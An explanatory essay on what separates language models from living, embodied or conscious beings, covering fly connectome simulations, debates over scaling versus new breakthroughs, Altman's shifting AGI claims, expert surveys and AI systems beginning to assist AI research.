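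### Acting like a person, copying one, and being alive

Calling a machine human-like may mean that it behaves like a person. GPT-5 can write a condolence letter that the reader can't tell from a friend's. But nobody built GPT-5 to compute what happens in a grieving body, such as the release of stress hormones. Software that did so would be simulating an organism, which is a separate achievement. A simulation can copy many of an animal's parts and still not behave like the animal. Simulated flies built in 2026 from complete maps of the nervous system could not walk unaided.

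A living thing takes in energy and uses it to maintain and repair itself, which a simulated fly doesn't do. An oak is alive but behaves nothing like a person and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing, so consciousness can hardly be what makes something alive. Consciousness doesn't require behaviour, since a patient completely paralysed by illness may be awake and hear everything in the room without being able to show it.

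### Goals that come from staying alive

One argument that intelligence depends on life starts from goals. An animal's body has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. When its blood sugar runs low it gets hungry, so it has a reason to act that no designer gave it. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, contrast this constant self-directed activity with AI systems, which learn mostly from data people selected. They argue that even a simple animal needs some model of its own internal state, whether or not it has one of the outside world.

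In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said language models have none. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton replied that a real goal involves changing the world, and that predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive. Patel then raised models trained by reinforcement learning to solve olympiad problems. Sutton accepted that these can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case, because an agent can compute consequences in mathematics but has to learn them from experience in the physical world.

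Sutton's argument supports training by reward, but such training doesn't require a living system. A chess program rewarded for winning has a goal in his sense. Looking after oneself doesn't require life either, and it isn't enough for intelligence. A robot vacuum cleaner does it by returning to its charger when its battery runs low.

Drives might still give an animal something that a single reward doesn't, because hunger, pain and curiosity guide it through situations nobody foresaw, while a developer usually has to define success separately for each kind of task. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving machines signals that resemble pain and pleasure, as a basis for artificial emotions. If this worked, a machine would have drives without being alive.

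### Bodies, and maps of things that are not places

Fellous and colleagues report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment, or having a body that senses and acts, is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. Their main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. But those agents also all have DNA and descend from the same early life, so a feature they share isn't necessarily one that intelligence needs.

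Their definition of a body is also broad. The body may be simulated, as long as the system senses its surroundings, acts on them in continuous feedback and keeps an identity over time. A software agent that edits files and reads the results comes fairly close, though it doesn't keep an identity from one session to the next.

Pezzulo and colleagues offer better evidence from the brain's navigation system. As a rat explores a room, some neurons fire when it is in one particular place, and others fire at points that form a regular grid. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a sound that changed in pitch, and had to release the lever at a target pitch. Neurons of the kind that normally respond to location fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular fictional characters were. When they later used this knowledge to make judgements,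 brain scans showed a grid-like pattern in the same region.

So people probably do some of their abstract thinking with brain systems that evolved for navigation. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that humans attach language to an understanding gained by acting, while many robot developers start with a language model and add sight and movement. But evolution's route may not be the only one. The new proofs of 2026 came from systems built on language models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstract reasoning must always start from a body.

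In 2022, neuroscientists and AI researchers led by Anthony Zador, including LeCun and Bengio, proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal would have to match a real one's abilities, such as a beaver's dam-building or a squirrel's jumping through trees. This would expose weaknesses that don't show in conversation, but it would measure only behaviour. A robot squirrel that jumped well enough would pass even if its designers had not copied any of a squirrel's internal workings.

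### Ghosts and animals

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. He gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. The zebra has had no time to learn such a complicated skill, so evolution must have built it in. Language models start from imitation instead. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning the practical way to bring a network to a point where reinforcement learning can take over.

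Pezzulo and colleagues cite findings that fit the zebra example. Grid-like activity can appear in an animal's brain before the animal has any experience of navigating. They also describe recordings from 109 neurons of a roundworm that researchers held still in a tiny chamber. The worm's neural activity kept passing through patterns that accompany crawling forward, reversing and turning in a freely moving worm. The recordings show that these patterns can run without movement or feedback, but not how much of this activity the worm had before it first moved.

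Patel objected that evolution can't have stored knowledge the way a language model's weights do, because the genome holds too little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 billion bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. That is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Evolution must therefore have supplied rules for growing a brain and for learning, rather than a list of connections.

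Karpathy agreed that some learning method must be encoded there, but replied that pretraining also teaches the network general ways of spotting and continuing patterns, as well as facts. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core". His contrast between ghosts and animals is therefore about their origins, and doesn't imply that a ghost must be less capable. When he predicted that useful agents would take about a decade, he blamed practical shortcomings such as poor computer use and the lack of continual learning.

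Sutton puts more weight on what animals have in common. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language was "just a small veneer on the surface". Squirrels learn without school, and he thinks most human learning also comes from prediction and trial and error. Patel replied that no squirrel has gone to the moon. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to more basic learning.

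Nobody has built an artificial squirrel, so the claim that doing so would cover most of the distance to human-like intelligence remains untested. Language models lack a squirrel's abilities but have still achieved more than the word "veneer" suggests. In 2026, according to Sequoia Capital, Sutton put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is much more than a veneer, though he gave no method for measuring that share.

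### Whether consciousness needs life

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, separates intelligence from consciousness in Scientific American's *What Does It ‘Feel’ Like to Be a Chatbot?*. He says intelligence is about doing things, such as dodging a car or learning to program, while consciousness is about states of being, such as feeling pain or seeing a blue sky. He expects AGI fairly soon and expects it to feel nothing.

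Koch bases his argument on integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the physical power of a system's parts to affect one another. A transistor feeds into a handful of others, while a neuron in the cortex connects with tens of thousands, so the theory implies that today's computers aren't conscious, whatever program they run. Koch compares simulating a brain to simulating a storm, which doesn't make it rain inside the computer.

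The rival global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. On that view, a computer with the right program would be conscious. A supporter could answer Koch that some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator gives real sums. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like addition, which a computer can actually do, or more like rain, which it can only simulate. A public contest between the two theories in 2023 didn't settle it. Intelligence is more clearly like addition, because a proof is equally valid whether a program or a person finds it.

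Koch's theory doesn't require life. He thinks a computer with brain-like physical connections could be as conscious as a person. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that consciousness may require life. In his account, a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive, which it does by constantly predicting and adjusting things like heartbeat and blood chemistry. Emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside, and other experience builds on them. A computer program has no body chemistry to regulate and can stop and restart without harm, so on this view even a perfect copy of a brain's computations might feel nothing.

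Seth presents this as a possibility, not a proof. It is difficult to test because every creature that people confidently call conscious is alive, and researchers can't remove the life to see whether the experience remains. If he is right, GPT-5 was not conscious and no larger model of its kind will be, but language models could still come to outperform people at every kind of work.

### From a worm to a mouse

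The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) says that, after years of failed efforts, researchers have only recently begun to simulate the worm's whole brain, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviour.

The next large step came in October 2024, when the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple simulation that predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones drive feeding. Other teams had built detailed simulated bodies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes one with 65 body segments and 122 separate joint movements, and another with 67 segments that can fly.

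Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain in this way. Google and its partners are trying to map the hippocampus, which has about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Larger simulations exist, but their builders generated the connections from general knowledge of cell types and pathways. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Around the same time, a team at the Jülich research centre in Germany showed that a network of 20 billion simple neurons, about the number in the human cortex, could fit on one supercomputer.

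| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | State of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | Some behaviour, imperfectly |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 with the nerve cord | Complete for two adults | Reflexes and commands, but no unaided walking or stable flight |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | Small pieces | Cortex-sized network with estimated connections |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | Tiny pieces | Cortex-sized network of simple neurons seems feasible |

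Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. A supercomputer may be able to simulate as many neurons as a human cortex contains, but nobody knows how to connect them to reproduce a person.

### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington published an experiment in reply. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated between the two. The simulated fly walked, and since a worm has no legs, the ability to walk must have come from the training.

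Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join its parts together. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus said that any random network joined to the body in that way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show whether its fly was more accurate than that. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller, but here too, good movement doesn't by itself show that the wiring mattered.

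Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, tested what the wiring does without that kind of training. His study is a single-author preprint, so it needs confirmation, but it is more careful than the company's video. He used two newer diagrams, which cover the nerve cord (a fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) as well as the brain. One, from a female, has 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses, and the other, from a male, has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses.

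Each simulated neuron follows the rule

τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, g is its input, and τ is 20 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g changes by a fixed weight times the number of synapses between the two neurons, rising if the synapses excite and falling if they inhibit. The input then fades within milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts first, the neuron fires and resets. With these constants, a resting neuron in the male fly fires if about 250 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

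The wiring alone produced several real functions. Sugar on the mouthparts made the simulated fly extend its proboscis in every run. When Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections across the whole nervous system, the neuron that drives this movement stopped firing. When he pushed a leg joint, the fly's motor neurons resisted the movement in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles. In the male, a disc looming on one side activated the escape neurons.

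But the simulated fly never held itself up. Its standing height was that of a limp body, its six legs didn't coordinate, and it tipped over. In free flight, it tilted past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. It moved properly only after Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers for walking and flight, which the wiring could steer.

He also rebuilt the experiment behind *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which had reported that a simulated fly could find food by smell and that versions with shuffled wiring could not. In his version, the fly with the real wiring reached an average of 22.8 of 32 food sources, compared with 30.25 in the original, and the fly with shuffled wiring reached 6.2. The researchers had written a rule by hand that slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger. Without that rule, the fly with the real wiring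 reached only 1.9, the same as random wandering.

The wiring affected the rule through only one number, which measured how attractive the smell was. When Muñoz Arias held that number constant, the real wiring scored 23.5 and the shuffled wiring 22.9. The programmers' rule had therefore controlled the navigation, using the fly's nervous system only to determine that the smell was good.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

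A connectome records which neurons connect and by how many synapses, but not how strong each synapse is, so simulators usually assume all synapses are equally strong. Real flies extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar, but neither of the simulated flies did. The connectome included all the sensory neurons in the feet and their connections, but their paths to the proboscis were 20 to 500 times weaker than those from the mouth. Muñoz Arias concludes that a network using synapse counts as connection strengths can't carry this signal.

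The diagrams also omit most electrical connections, in which current passes directly between neighbouring neurons through channels called gap junctions. In the fly's smell circuit, certain neurons excite others largely through gap junctions, but the simulation modelled this excitation as coming from the chemical synapses between them. Another neuron had the wrong sign, so it excited neurons it should have inhibited. Until Muñoz Arias removed the faulty pathway and corrected the sign, an odour could set off activity that never died down in about 7,900 of the female's neurons.

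Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole circuits respond when an animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. A diagram of connections doesn't show these effects. It also doesn't show how synapses change with experience, so the simulated flies couldn't learn anything lasting, a limitation they shared with GPT-5.

The body matters as well. With the same walking controller, Muñoz Arias's flies moved at about 5 to 14 millimetres per second, depending on which artificial muscles he used. So some properties of an animal's behaviour aren't in its nervous system. A full simulation of a person would presumably also have to include hormones and the organs that respond to them.

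### Why a larger text predictor does not get closer

The measurements that would improve a simulated fly, such as synapse strengths and the timing of neuromodulators, have to come from experiments on flies. Training a language model with more text or computing power won't supply them. If a character in a story says she hasn't eaten since yesterday, a good text predictor will assign a high probability to her looking for food, but pretraining would push it to compute her blood sugar only if that helped predict the next word.

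Conversely, correcting every fault in the simulated fly would not enable it to write an email. The forecast that GPT-5 would be far from a simulated living being was correct, but it would have been correct for a text predictor of any size, so it could not be used to predict how capable GPT-5 would be.

### Feathers and wings

The usual reply is that aircraft fly without feathers. An airliner can't do everything a bird can, but it really does fly, and it carries hundreds of people across an ocean. Hua, in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, quotes Karpathy's suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift in research, where AGI now means mastery of core skills such as learning and reasoning rather than "perfect human emulation".

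The comparison with aircraft is of limited help in deciding which features of living beings intelligence requires. Engineers know that aircraft need wings but not feathers because the theory of lift covers both birds and aircraft. No theory of intelligence is as well established. Hunger may be unnecessary and lasting memory essential, but researchers can only find out by building systems without each feature and seeing what they can't do.

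How much the gap between a language model and a living being matters depends on what people mean by "human-like":

| Meaning of "human-like" | What a machine would need |
|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Competence, plus robots for physical jobs |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Those abilities, including lasting memory |
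| Acquires any skill a person can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Efficient learning, plus a body for physical skills |
| Acts as capably as an animal in its surroundings (embodied Turing test) | A real or simulated body and good control of it |
| Works inside as a person does | A simulation of the nervous system and probably of much of the body |
| Feels as a person does | The right program, the right physical structure or life itself, depending on the theory |

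Under the first four meanings, a machine doesn't need to simulate an organism, and GPT-5's distance from human intelligence depends on what it can do. A hospital that wants help reading scans can ignore the last two meanings, but they matter to a drug company that hopes to test a treatment on a simulated brain. GPT-5 could not replace that simulation, even if it wrote well about neurons. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to switch a machine off needs to know whether the machine can feel, which performance scores can't show.

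## Whether scale, known methods or a new discovery would close the gap

Critics of scaling have named lasting memory, a world model, efficient learning and a living body as things that general intelligence needs and that a larger language model would still lack. Whatever the ingredient is, call it X, the argument has the same form:

1. Current models lack X.
2. X does not grow with scale.
3. General intelligence needs X.
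4. Therefore scaling will not produce general intelligence.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Critics usually cite models' mistakes as evidence that models lack X, and examples from people or animals as evidence that general intelligence needs X. They seldom offer separate evidence that X does not grow with scale. Many infer this from the fact that current models lack X, but larger models may gain abilities that current ones lack.

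### From a lack to a limit

LeCun gave an example in 2022 that shows how this inference can fail. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because he believed that no text explains this. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly within a year, contradicting his prediction. Its success doesn't prove that it had a good world model, because answering the question is much easier than planning a push.

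A score near zero can also hide steady improvement. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time finishes about one task in a million. At 70% it still finishes fewer than one in a thousand, at 90% about one in eight, and at 99% about four in five. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

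Researchers could get better evidence by training a family of models with the same recipe but with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute. They would grade X with partial credit and fit a line:

score = a + b log₁₀ C

Here C is the training compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. If b stayed near zero for X while other abilities improved, that would be good evidence that X does not grow with scale. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can't provide this evidence, because OpenAI changed its methods and probably used at most six times as much compute for GPT-5.

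A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence still. Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that recent papers have proved some of the transformer's worst properties to be structural, meaning that more data or compute can't remove them. He cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation needed to compare tokens must grow with the square of the text's length, given a standard assumption about which computations are hard. This limits how efficiently a transformer can read a very long text. But the proof doesn't show that general intelligence requires reading one, and a model that works from short notes avoids much of the computation.

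Scale alone wouldn't let a model keep learning by changing its weights, because developers freeze large models just as they freeze small ones. The disagreement there is about whether general intelligence needs changing weights or could rely on notes instead. For most other ingredients of general intelligence, there is little evidence that scale won't help. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and described the doubt as a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't create superintelligence.

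### From a trend to a general ability

People who expect scaling to succeed make a similar leap. Because scores on many tests have risen smoothly with compute, they infer that abilities nobody has measured will rise too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that more training compute and better algorithms each increased effective compute about threefold a year, which together made about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", changes such as tools and longer reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. He compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school student. He found it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and argued that this required only that existing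 trends continue.

His forecast has held up better than most from 2024, especially for programming. But the straight lines measure effective compute, and the school ages are his interpretation of the abilities that compute produces. A clever student who can answer chemistry questions can also learn a summer job within a week, which GPT-4 could not do. The comparison therefore works only if a model with the tested abilities also has the untested ones, as people usually do.

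A language model can improve at some abilities without improving at others. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet gained nothing in memory storage, retrieval or speed. Self-driving cars are a more extreme case. According to Transformer, Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, which amounts to hundreds of human lifetimes, and it still can't write an article. Language models are far more versatile than Waymo's system, so it is more reasonable to expect their unmeasured abilities to improve, but a chart of their measured abilities doesn't establish that this will happen.

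Even tests based on real work leave out parts of a job. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with that of human professionals. Spider's Web's *Twórca ChatGPT odpływa. „Nie odkryliście mojego geniuszu* (2025) reports that the experts rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work as equal or better in 74.1% of cases, and that OpenAI put the cost at less than 1% of an expert's. On a generous reading, this comes close to OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI. But GDPval tasks come with written instructions, whereas much of a job consists of working out what needs doing and learning from mistakes to do it better.

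Forecasters could test whether a smooth trend reflects general ability by choosing some tasks in advance, keeping them out of both the training data and the trend, and predicting the scores. If the predictions were accurate for tasks such as six months of video editing, the trend would be much better evidence of general ability.

### What counts as scaling

Reasoning models show how hard it is to separate scaling from discovery. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond's postgraduate science questions. In 2024 o1 answered about 70% correctly, roughly as well as people with doctorates in the subject. OpenAI achieved this by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, not by making the model 100 times larger. People who had said in 2023 that larger text predictors would not be enough could therefore claim to be right. Optimists about scaling could also claim to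 be right, because reinforcement learning was decades old and the new models were still transformers that improved with more compute.

Amodei, one such optimist, has long argued that compute, plentiful data and a suitable training goal matter far more than clever techniques. He thinks reinforcement learning now improves with compute as steadily as pretraining did. In January 2025 he said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two to three years away. On this view, further research mostly improves methods that developers already have.

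OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models could go, and that "it is going to go to AGI." He cited better models that OpenAI could already see coming that year. That is a good reason to expect progress, but it doesn't settle how far the same architecture can go.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gives about even odds that AGI will need one or two further breakthroughs. He has noted that systems able to win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad can still make elementary mistakes, which a general intelligence would not be expected to make. In autumn 2024 he thought AGI might be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away.

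In *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest to say that ChatGPT is*, Marcus presents Hassabis as a convert to the view that ChatGPT is a dead end and that the field must turn to world models. Giving even odds that known methods will be enough is a much weaker position. Someone can also think language models need an important addition and still expect them to be a large part of AGI.

### How networks and symbols could work together

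Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A symbol is a discrete item, such as a name or a relation, and a program applies the rules to it exactly.

Suppose a system helps people with their family history. A neural network reads a letter in which a man calls Ruth his mother and says that she was Ida's daughter. It writes two facts into a database: parent(Ruth, the writer) and parent(Ida, Ruth). A separate program holds the rule

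parent(x, y) and parent(y, z) → grandparent(x, z)

It matches Ida to x, Ruth to y and the writer to z, and infers that Ida is the writer's grandmother. The network then puts this into a sentence. The rule works equally well for names that never appeared in the training text. The system can also show which facts it used, and those facts stay in the database after the conversation ends.

The weak point is the translation from language into symbols. If the network reads "Ruth was born in Ida" in the letter and records Ida as a person instead of a town, the program will reason correctly from a false fact. Many ideas are also hard to state as exact rules. Transformer describes how AI researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules, which left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words. A network can learn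 some of that knowledge from examples, which is the main reason for combining networks with symbolic programs. One reader of Marcus's post about Hassabis objected that nobody knows how to build a world model that functions like a human one, and that symbolic AI had already failed to do it.

Developers already combine neural networks and symbols to some extent. A language model uses exact rules when it writes a program, runs it and reads the result, or when it submits a proof to Lean. Marcus can reasonably call this support for his view. But if language models can keep producing such tools when a task requires them, as Astra did in ARC Prize's games, he will have been right that capable systems use symbols but wrong that developers have to build them in.

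### Altman's statements from 2025 onwards

Altman has moved between these positions. In November 2023 he said that AGI needed another breakthrough. In January 2025, TIME reported, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that the company was turning to superintelligence and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

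OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so Sam Altman may have decided that training models to reason was the breakthrough he had been waiting for. His confidence led to rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI, and within weeks he was telling fans to cut their expectations "100x", according to Fortune (2025).

At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Sam Altman said the model still could not learn continuously. The next month, he predicted that by 2030 there would be extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In December he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" unnoticed, because nobody agreed on what it was. He proposed superintelligence as a clearer target, which he defined as a system that does a job such as running a country, a large company or a research laboratory better than the best person could. According to Spider's Web, he thought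 superintelligence was still very far away.

In the same interview, he expected the next big breakthrough to be "infinite, perfect memory", which OpenAI was working towards for 2026. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* quotes him as calling the memory of existing systems "very crude, very early". He described an assistant that remembers every document and conversation in someone's life. It would never forget what an editor told it, but it might still fail to become a better editor, so perfect memory would only partly solve the problem Patel describes.

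Altman then told *Forbes*, for a profile published in February 2026, that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". According to Techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*, he said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Forbes* that he didn't think AGI was anywhere close and, according to Gizmodo, added, "It's not about Sam or me declaring it."

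On 14 February Altman told student programmers at Stanford, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to be as big a gain as transformers had been over LSTMs, an older type of network that read text one word at a time. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as a significant retreat from Altman's position in January 2025. He pointed out that Altman didn't claim to have found such an architecture, and inferred that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

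The rest of the talk doesn't support that reading. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that Altman expected AGI to exist by the time that year's sophomores graduated, normally in 2028. One of Marcus's readers, who had watched the whole talk, added that the architecture remark answered a question about which area of AI was as undervalued as OpenAI had been in 2016. Altman also thought that models were finally smart enough to help find a better architecture. So he was predicting that such an architecture exists, but he did not make AGI depend on finding it.

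Marcus had a better case in the *Forbes* interview. If AGI still needs many medium-sized breakthroughs, OpenAI did not fully know how to build it in January 2025, at least not in the way an engineer knows how to build a bridge. But medium-sized breakthroughs are still less than the "major breakthroughs" in Marcus's title.

Within days of the Stanford talk, Altman was optimistic again, saying in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). In August OpenAI's leaders gave Heath long interviews for *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general y por qué Sam Altman asegura* (2026) reports from those interviews that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI before the end of the year. He hoped Astra would be the company's first model to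 invent new things in a way that mattered, an ability he considered especially close to what he means by AGI. That standard resembles the new physics he asked for in 2023 but is easier to meet.

Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, estimated that the company had come about 80% of the way. As Infobae points out, there is no scale for measuring this. The percentage also wouldn't show how hard the remaining part is. If the missing fifth is lasting learning, it could take longer than everything before it. In September Altman told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. The company's leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have investors and customers to persuade.

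### What surveys of experts asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the best-known survey on this question for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The survey covered 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

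Some respondents to the AAAI survey may have taken "current AI approaches" to mean larger pretrained models, and others to mean everything in use at the time, including reasoning models that were only a few months old. A researcher who expected AGI within five years from transformers with one new memory method could have answered "very unlikely". The survey is good evidence that most respondents thought something was missing, but weak evidence about when AGI will come. It was also published before GPT-5 and the results of 2026.

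*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers to a different question. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel of experts how likely it was that most panellists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. Assuming that this does happen before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that excelled in nine-tenths of those occupations would not qualify, though it might easily meet OpenAI's definition.

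A forecaster might choose 2050 because they think a new discovery is needed, because they expect compute to grow slowly, or because they think a few occupations will be very hard for AI to master. So although the panel and the AAAI's respondents both sound sceptical, they don't necessarily agree.

The experts' record on benchmarks is a reason to shorten these timelines somewhat. In 2026 the institute found that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But models improve fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about benchmarks and still be right about the last few occupations.

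### AI systems that look for the missing ingredient

Altman's remark at Stanford contains an argument that could hold even if the critics' three premises are true. Scaling may never directly produce X, the missing ingredient, but it may produce systems good enough at AI research to discover it. The lack of X would then only delay general intelligence. The argument works only if that research doesn't require X, or if people can supply it.

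OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. In August, Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had described Astra as such an intern. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

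Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Amodei wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry".

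Large shares like these can produce modest gains in speed. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the 26% that Claude led would have taken 26% of the researchers' time. Even if Claude finished it instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Claude presumably helps with that part too, so the true figure could be higher. But even if AI did 90% of the work ten times faster, research would go only about five times as fast. The slowest remaining part, such as waiting for a large training run, increasingly limits the overall speed.

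Evidence from ordinary programming fits this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours that OpenAI's automated research intern carried out.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested research ability more directly by giving Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome suggests that coding an experiment is now easier for these systems than producing research that specialists accept.

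So far, broad measures of capability don't show AI research speeding itself up. Altman said on 1 December 2026 that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected further acceleration in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, close to its pace since late 2024. AI assistance may still matter a great deal by helping laboratories keep up that pace as further gains get harder. The index can't yet reflect whatever the research systems of autumn 2026 have discovered.

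Whether AI systems can find the missing ingredient probably depends on how quickly someone can test a candidate. A new architecture is relatively quick to test, because a program can train small versions overnight and compare their prediction errors, although the design that does best at small scale may not do best at large scale. Learning on the job takes much longer to test. To find out whether a new system improves over six months as much as Patel's human editors do, researchers have to wait six months or find a shorter test that reliably predicts the result.
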